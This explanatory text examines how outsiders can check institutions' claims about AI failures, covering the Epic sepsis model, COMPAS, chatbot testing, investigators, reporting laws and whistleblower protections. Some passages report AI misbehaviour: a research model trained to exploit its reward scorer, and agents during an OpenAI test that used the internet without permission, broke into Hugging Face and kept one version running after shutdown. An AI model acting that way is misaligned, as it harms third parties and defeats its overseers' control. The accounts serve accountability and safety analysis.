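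- what the operator saw on the screen, including scores and warnings;
- access logs showing who opened the result, approved it or overrode it;
- the original device, switched off, and all its sensor data;
- records of what the device sent to the company and what anyone later deleted;
- earlier complaints and test results about the same fault.

The institution should also suspend automatic deletion and check its backups. If it can't publish the logs, it can publish their hashes. The hash of a long file reveals nothing useful about its contents, but if a court later obtained the logs, anyone could confirm that they had not changed since the hashes were published. The hashes would not prove that nobody altered the logs earlier.

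### Testing the system: Epic's sepsis model

Outsiders who can't get the records may still be able to test the system. A well-known example is a model from Epic, an American company that makes software for hospital records. Hundreds of hospitals used the model to predict *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's own documents reported good results, but outsiders had published little evidence on how well it worked.

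In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its accuracy with the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. They found 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

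Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The researchers set the alert level within the range Epic recommended, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning matters, since a lower alert level would catch more cases but cause more false alarms. It can't explain the whole gap, though, because the area under the curve covers every possible alert level. A fairer objection is that the results came from one health system. A later study by Patrick Lyons and colleagues, published in 2023, found that the model's accuracy varied considerably across nine hospitals.

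In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, made the model less reliant on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders can score well without giving them new information.

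Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested for this problem at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model's area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before patients met the definition of sepsis, and about 0.5 when they counted only those from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion. A company and its critics could therefore report very different but accurate figures for the same model.

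A weak predictor can still be useful. In a randomised trial at an Ohio hospital, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when staff saw the model's warnings. The Michigan results show that the model often missed sepsis, but not that patients would have done better without it. They also can't show whether the model failed a particular patient, because checking that would require the patient's scores.

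### COMPAS and two meanings of "fair"

Sometimes both sides agree on the data and still reach opposite conclusions. The program COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and some American courts have used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. They concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, denied it.

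The published data supports both sides' main figures. "Higher risk" here means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

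ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe's William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan emphasised the last row in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016). They argued that a higher-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way for each.

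Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why the two standards conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. The share of non-reoffenders who get a higher-risk label must then be:

*p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)*

This is about 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants. If *v* and *m* were the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* would still have a higher false alarm rate. No program can equalise all three rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect.

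More data would therefore not have settled the dispute, which is partly about values. A person who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about false alarms, while a judge may care more about whether a label is equally reliable for everyone. The data also relies on police records, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the reoffending rates in the first row are skewed. When a company denies that its system is biased, it helps to ask which rate it means and what the other rates are.

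### Rerunning a chatbot

Testing a chatbot seems easier, since anyone can type in the same question. But a harmless answer may say little about a rare failure. Suppose that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in every 1,000 runs, and that each run is independent. The chance that one run is clean is 0.999. The chance that 100 runs are all clean is:

*0.999 × 0.999 × … (100 times) = 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90*

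If an AI system gives a dangerous answer to a question about once in 1,000 runs, a tester who asks it 100 times will miss the failure about 90% of the time. The tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if a million people asked that question, about 1,000 of them would get the dangerous answer.

A company's failure to reproduce a rare fault should also change a reader's mind very little. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of producing 100 clean runs, compared with 100% for a system that never fails in this way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9, which would lower a reader's confidence in the complaint from 56% to 53%, about as much as the benefits agency's blanket denial did. But if the complaint is that the chatbot fails half the time, ten clean runs are strong evidence against it, because a chatbot that failed that often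 would produce them only about once in 1,000 attempts.

A company that says it couldn't reproduce a failure should state how many times it tried, and with which version, settings and instructions. Critics should do the same. Someone who runs a question 5,000 times and publishes the one bad answer has shown that the failure can happen, but readers also need to know about the other 4,999. Even thousands of runs may not reproduce a failure that depended on earlier messages the tester doesn't have.

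In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur. For each question in a small test set, they calculated how likely the model was to respond in a particular harmful way, even if it hadn't done so. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added questions, and found that extending the trend could predict harmful behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The method forecasts a model's general behaviour, so it can make an alleged failure more or less plausible but can't confirm that it happened. It also works best with the model's internal probabilities, which many companies do not fully share.

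Access also made a difference in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but most journalists and outside researchers are in the fourth team's position. If they question a commercial model and find nothing wrong, the company can't reasonably cite that as proof that the fault doesn't exist.

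## Official investigators and internal reviews

Many official investigators can issue a *subpoena*, a legal order to testify or hand over records, so they don't have to rely on cooperation or clever testing. Lying to them or destroying evidence is usually a crime, so an institution risks far more by misleading an investigator than by misleading a newspaper.

Investigators can still be wrong. Their findings deserve more trust if the investigators don't answer to the institution they are examining, can compel evidence, see the raw data instead of a summary, and publish enough for others to check their work.

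Bayes' rule shows how much an investigator's independence matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks an accusation is 56% likely to be true. If an in-house reviewer would report "no fault" for 95% of innocent institutions and 70% of guilty ones, that report would lower the reader's confidence in the accusation to about 48%. If an independent investigator would clear 90% of innocent institutions and 10% of guilty ones, the same finding would lower it to about 12%.

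### Four kinds of investigator

| Investigator | Answers to | Publishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Its own board, outside the transport department | Its reports and much of the evidence | Can recommend changes but not order them |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator | The transport secretary | Recalls, crash data and some case files | May have to criticise its own earlier oversight |
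| Pentagon inspector general | The defence secretary and Congress | Many reports, often redacted | The secretary can block some inquiries |
| Military command inquiry | The commander | Whatever the command chooses to release | The accused institution controls the result |

The NTSB looks for causes and can't fine anyone. Federal law keeps its conclusions about cause out of lawsuits for damages, which is one reason its finding on the Katy crash does not settle the family's case. The NTSB lets companies help gather facts, since they understand their own products, but its own staff do the analysis.

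That arrangement broke down after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, in 2018, killing the driver. Tesla publicly blamed him while the investigation was still open, and the NTSB removed the company from the inquiry, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2020 the board concluded that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier, which Tesla's account had left out. The board also supported Tesla's criticism of the driver, finding that he had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone.

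An inspector general investigates a department from inside it. The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, 2025) examined how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used the messaging app Signal to share details of an air strike. A deputy general counsel offered extra context but no documents to support it, so the office left this unsupported claim out of the body of the report and printed it with management's comments. Readers could therefore see the claim and know that nobody had verified it.

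The office is less independent than that example suggests. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025 (Shane, 2025). That November, House Oversight Democrats (2025) objected to Hegseth's overhaul of the office. The law also lets a defence secretary stop an inquiry that needs operational plans or intelligence if stopping it is necessary for national security, but Congress must be notified. Officials may also refuse to help. According to Representative Crow's office, the inspector general found that the Pentagon had failed to cooperate with a review of its work to protect civilians.

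An inspector general also chooses which questions to investigate. DoW OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* examines whether commanders followed the six phases of the official targeting process. The command has been striking suspected drug boats, but the review will not examine whether those strikes were legal, according to the radio station AM 870 The Answer. If the review finds that everyone followed the process, the Pentagon should not cite that as proof that the strikes were lawful.

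A command inquiry has excellent access because an officer can order service members to cooperate, but the report usually goes back to the commander whose forces are under suspicion. The television station KEYT reported that the Minab inquiry was assigned to an outside general. This made the fact-finding more independent, but Central Command still controlled the report.

Central Command also restricted what other parts of the military could learn. CNN's sources said it had "locked down" the interviews, according to The Jerusalem Post. Analysts had assessed the damage within a week, but by early July commanders had not ordered the fuller review that the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out next. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of earlier strikes on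 Iran had contradicted Trump's claims. The agency's director later lost his job. Both explanations could be true, and neither shows what the review would have found.

The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Democratic senators demanded the report and asked for an unclassified version for the public, a briefing and a plan to prevent similar errors. A Pentagon official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was still going on.

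Military commands can publish such findings when they want to. Seven months after a 2017 ambush in Niger killed four American soldiers, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) completed a public summary, *Oct 2017 Niger Ambush Summary of Investigation* (2018). More than nine months after the Minab strike, there was no comparable document.

### Duties to report an incident

Investigators can't examine an incident they never hear about, so some laws require companies to report certain events.

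| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | A serious crash on a public road with automation on at any time in the 30 seconds before | Five days | Third amended version took effect in June 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a likely causal link to a high-risk AI system | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases | Originally due to apply in August 2026; affected by a delay to the high-risk rules |
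| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident involving one of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The conditions that trigger a report matter as much as the deadlines. Under NHTSA's order, a company must report a qualifying crash even if it is certain that its software did nothing wrong. A report is therefore not an admission of fault, and a company can't avoid filing one by disputing the cause. Under Article 73, the provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. A company that sincerely believes its AI played no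 part may conclude that it has nothing to report, so the regulator might never hear about a case in which the AI's role is disputed.

Article 73 also helps preserve evidence by requiring a provider to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and in May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to delay the main rules for those systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In practice, that postpones much of Article 73.

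California's definition is narrow. It covers injuries or deaths from a loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, some thefts of models, and the kind of deception described earlier. A model could break into another company's computers without injuring anyone and fall outside all four categories.

The public sees only part of what companies report. NHTSA publishes crash data, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version and their description of what happened. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. EU authorities have to protect trade secrets.

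Military use mostly falls outside these laws. The EU's law excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California does not count lawful activity by the federal government as a catastrophic risk, and New York's amended law largely follows California's approach. NHTSA's order covers crashes on public roads. None of the four would have required the Pentagon to report what Maven did before the Minab strike.

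### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, which dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

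Cruise accurately told the press that another car had hit the woman first and that its own vehicle had braked hard to reduce the impact. But the video it showed reporters ended before its vehicle dragged her.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials from the city, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV later said the video it saw had ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full recording on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video at the first meeting.

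Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. In January 2024 it reported that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. The firm believed that staff had played the full video, or tried to, but a poor internet connection had probably made it hard for some officials to see. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because they had planned to let the video "speak for itself". The firm criticised Cruise's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to deceive them.

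Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of Cruise's crash report, which left out the dragging. NHTSA's order at the time required the report within one day of the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that postponed prosecution. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission.

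The fines were small for Cruise, which had cost General Motors billions. Losing its permits did more damage. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

Omitting the worst part of an accident from a press statement is misleading but often legal. The reporting order required Cruise to describe the crash to a regulator in writing, which made the same omission a federal offence. Quinn Emanuel's report deserves some credit for exposing facts that embarrassed Cruise, which was paying for it. But on intent, which mattered most to Cruise's legal position, the firm's findings were more lenient than the statement Cruise later agreed to with prosecutors.

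### Microsoft's two reviews

An honest internal review can also miss the problem because of what it examines. In May 2025, Microsoft responded to reports that the Israeli military was using the company's Azure cloud service and AI tools in the war in Gaza. Microsoft said it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. It said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found "no evidence to date" that the military had used these products to target or harm people.

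In the same statement, Microsoft said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli military did on other companies' clouds. If the military had used the software there to choose targets, Microsoft would probably have found no sign of it in its files or from its employees. The review would have found nothing whether or not the accusation was true, so its result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for that kind of use.

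In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft opened a second review, this time led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's subscriptions.

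The second review was instead about whether the customer had broken Microsoft's terms. These forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the company could act without finding out whether anyone had been harmed. The reviewers still did not open the customer's data and used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and messages. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers.

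The September decision therefore shows that the earlier review was a poor reason to dismiss the accusations, but not that the May statement was a lie. Microsoft left some of the newspapers' reporting unconfirmed, including claims by intelligence sources that officers used the calls to prepare air strikes. A review limited to Microsoft's own records could not easily have settled those claims.

### OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face

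In July 2026 critics accused OpenAI of playing up AI's part in an incident, which companies usually play down. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had done it during a test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The dispute came to centre on the word "rogue" in that headline.

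Within two days, Combs (2026) asked whether OpenAI had underplayed or overstated the "unprecedented cyber incident". AI executives demanded more details. OpenAI promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, according to Fortune (2026), but its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

OpenAI published the report on 26 August. It blamed a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) as much as a failure of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company also said the models had been trying to complete tests of their hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

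Others thought this put too much blame on the models. A commentator at WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, called the incident a human failure to control the agents. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* argued that safeguards had failed and that the case did not show that AI was out of control. In September, Bolt's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) promoted a report that attributed the attack to human error.

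The most detailed criticism came in November. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, used OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct what its staff knew and when:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using the internet without permission but did not shut it down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
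| 5–7 July | A more serious alarm led to partial fixes, and then OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 10–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved |
| 23–29 July | It shut down the research models, stopped further work, and found one last version still running |

OpenAI's own account is good evidence of human failure because it makes the company look bad. People had several chances to stop the tests, and OpenAI didn't shut down the research models until two days after it told the public about the incident.

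The models' behaviour may also have mattered. Engadget also reports that some agents refused certain tasks for ethical reasons, while others carried on with the breach. Harm might have been avoided if every agent had refused, even with the same weak safeguards, and stronger safeguards might have stopped the same agents in May. The agents' behaviour and the managers' decisions could therefore both have contributed. OpenAI had already blamed both alignment and security in its August report, so the two sides disagree less about the facts than the headlines suggest.

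They disagree more about responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved will help the company present the event as new and unforeseeable. They would rather investigators first ask who set the goals, who loosened the rules and who decided to continue. This is sensible advice for a regulator, which can fine a company but not a model. But they also write that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI finding a version still running four days after the company had stopped work on the models.

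OpenAI's motives don't settle the matter either. Its admission of a break-in is credible because such an admission invites lawsuits. But a rogue model is a more convenient explanation than negligent management, and it can make the product sound powerful.

OpenAI's first announcement also covered only part of what happened. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had been active against Hugging Face as early as May. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI that other companies or researchers have since disclosed. A company can exaggerate how independently its AI acted while understating how much happened.

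Most of what is publicly known comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face, and a report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. That report did not assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or how well OpenAI had investigated itself, so it can't be used to clear the company on those points.

Official investigators may be able to fill these gaps. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. California has served a subpoena. Internal messages from 27 June and 7 July would be especially useful because they could show whether managers understood the risk when they let the tests continue.

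### The senators' request

No comparable set of outside investigators is examining the military's use of AI. On 21 September 2026, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, tried to start such an inquiry by asking Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to evidence about the Minab strike and the mistaken report on the Chinese ship. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they also wanted to know whether the military had kept secret other serious failures of AI targeting.

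That last request may be the most valuable, because journalists tend to hear about an error only if it is spectacular or someone leaks it. An inspector general could search targeting records for errors that never became news, and for cases where the software worked well.

The senators' letter cited "public reports" and added no operational details, so it is not evidence that AI caused either event. It described an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated data at Minab, which is only one reading of the evidence. The letter should not count as another source for Bloomberg's or CNN's story, even though all three senators sit on committees that oversee the military or intelligence agencies. If they had seen classified evidence, they might not have been free to say so.

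In March 2025, an earlier request for an inquiry, into Hegseth's Signal messages, came from both the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee and Reed, its top Democrat (Shane, 2025, *Senators request inquiry into military secrets shared on Signal app*). The inspector general took up the case about a week later (Shane, 2025, *Watchdog to investigate Hegseth’s sharing of airstrike info on Signal*), and the report came out that December. No Republican signed the 2026 letter. Senators in the minority can ask for an investigation, but they usually can't issue subpoenas without the majority's help.

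DoW OIG announced on 3 June that it and two other watchdogs had begun coordinating oversight of the Iran war, as the law requires. The inspectors general therefore did not need a new request to look at Minab. *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026) described this as a comprehensive review. Such a broad mandate could cover AI targeting, but it does not guarantee that anyone will examine Maven's logs.

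The Pentagon also has few people of its own to do this work. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 positions as of February 2026, according to Congress's audit agency (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

In October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited both incidents in a letter about Trump's own use of chatbots. They asked the White House for a briefing by 11 November (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They wrote that Americans had a right to know "if" the military had killed schoolchildren on a chatbot's faulty advice. Their wording was conditional, and no public evidence shows that a chatbot recommended the school. By early December there was no public sign that the briefing had taken place, or that an inspector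 general had opened the investigation that Warner, Reed and Coons wanted.

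## Whistleblowers and the channels that protect them

Outside investigations often depend on a *whistleblower*, an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to a superior, an authority or the public. Microsoft opened its second review only after newspapers published their sources' accounts. The public knows about the Chinese ship because people familiar with the episode spoke to CNN.

### From discovery to disclosure

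In a hypothetical case, an engineer works for the company that makes a hospital's triage software. She runs a test in which the software ranks some heart attack patients as low priority. Her manager postpones the fix until the next release. Two months later a patient gets worse while waiting, and the company says its software was not at fault.

The engineer has to choose whom to tell. She has the test result, her report and her manager's reply, which together show that the fault existed and that the company knew about it. She hasn't seen the hospital's records, so she can't say whether this patient got a wrong score or whether a nurse overrode it.

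| Recipient | What it can check | Where the disclosure can stall | Main risk to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's internal line | Test files, code and emails | With the managers she is complaining about | The company works out who she is |
| A regulator | Any records it has the power to demand | Outside its remit, or with too few technical staff | Its questions to the company point to her |
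| A legislature | Testimony, and records if it can issue a subpoena | With a majority that doesn't want an inquiry | Publicity, or a leak by staff |
| The press | Other sources, public documents, outside tests | With editors who can't confirm it | Dismissal or a lawsuit, with the least legal protection |

Reporting internally is usually the fastest way to get a fault fixed, and it leaves a dated record that the company received a warning. But the company controls the inquiry and the evidence. A report can also stall without anyone suppressing it, as the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school did.

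### Dangers that break no law

The engineer's legal position may depend on whether the fault broke a rule. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Congress has usually protected private-sector workers one industry at a time, often after a scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed Enron's collapse, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. These laws cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Federal employees can also report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if it breaks no law, but that rule doesn't cover private companies. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's goes further.

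There is a case for protecting only whistleblowers who report a legal violation. A court can decide whether a company broke a rule more easily than whether a risk was serious enough to justify a disclosure. Employers also fear that anyone who loses an argument about risk could claim protection. But legislators often write the rules for a new technology years after companies start selling it. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee.

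### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can discourage disclosures that the law would allow. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk.

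Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

Altman may be right that OpenAI never used the power, but the threat could still have kept people quiet. Before May 2024, an outsider might have taken the lack of public criticism from former staff to mean they had few concerns. If the agreements kept worried and contented people equally quiet, their silence was no evidence either way.

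In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were still legal. A California State Assembly analysis quoted the letter in support of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed.

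### Who is protected now

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. The EU has a broader one, and a federal bill is still before Congress.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Going public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for breaches of the law only | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | Not explicitly protected |
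| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Protected under some conditions |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers from AI | Not protected |

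California's SB 53 bans developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to block protected disclosures. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting line and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern.

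However, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The triage engineer's concern would not qualify, because her software harms patients one at a time.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies other gaps. It is unclear whether the law's "covered employees" include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. If only a few people are allowed to use the anonymous line, the company may be able to guess who used it. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue. The law does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower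 Protections*, also criticises the late amendments.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* protects many more people, including relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers must have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, but they don't have to be right. Organisations with 50 or more workers need an internal reporting channel that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. People can also go straight to an authority, which normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

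According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive, people who go public are usually protected only if they have already reported the breach and seen no adequate action. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, that the authority would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority is colluding with the company. Countries have written these conditions into national law in different ways, so early legal advice matters.

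An insider who reports to the company first and then to an authority could wait more than six months for both answers. The logs may have expired by then, so the first report should ask the recipient to preserve them.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, has its own whistleblowing channel. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an inbox through which people can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Others can use a separate complaints tool, but the European Commission requires them to identify themselves.

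The whistleblower tool opened in November 2025 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025), about eight months before the directive explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that people outside the EU can use the tool but are protected from retaliation only if EU law governs their contracts. An engineer in San Francisco could therefore send the AI Office a valuable report and get no protection from the directive.

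The AI Office could not properly check such reports until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand documents, examine models and fine companies. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has only 36 staff. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). If he was right, no insider had alerted the AI Office through the tool.

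### The American bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to a Senate committee in May 2025. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of that bill on 12 November. By early December there was no public sign that the protections had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills on advanced AI that Congress was also considering.

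The whistleblower bill would protect reports of dangers that break no law, but with a condition about the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, worry in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a company could point to almost any response and argue that the employee had no protection. They also want the bill to cover staff at outside organisations that test models, and employees whose visas depend on their employer. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement after a protected disclosure, but it would not ban agreements that frighten people out of disclosing. A securities regulation already bans such agreements for reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

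Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these rules. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination. The timing fits retaliation, but a company can also dismiss someone who objected to a product for an unrelated reason. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a disclosure, unless the company can show otherwise.

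Insiders can also influence legislators by resigning. Sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation largely motivated senators' talks on an AI safety bill in September 2026. A resignation is good evidence that someone is worried, but it gives outsiders little to check.

### Military and intelligence staff

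These laws would give little protection to someone who saw what Maven displayed before the Minab strike. The EU directive does not affect the rules on classified information. SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity covers this case too, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

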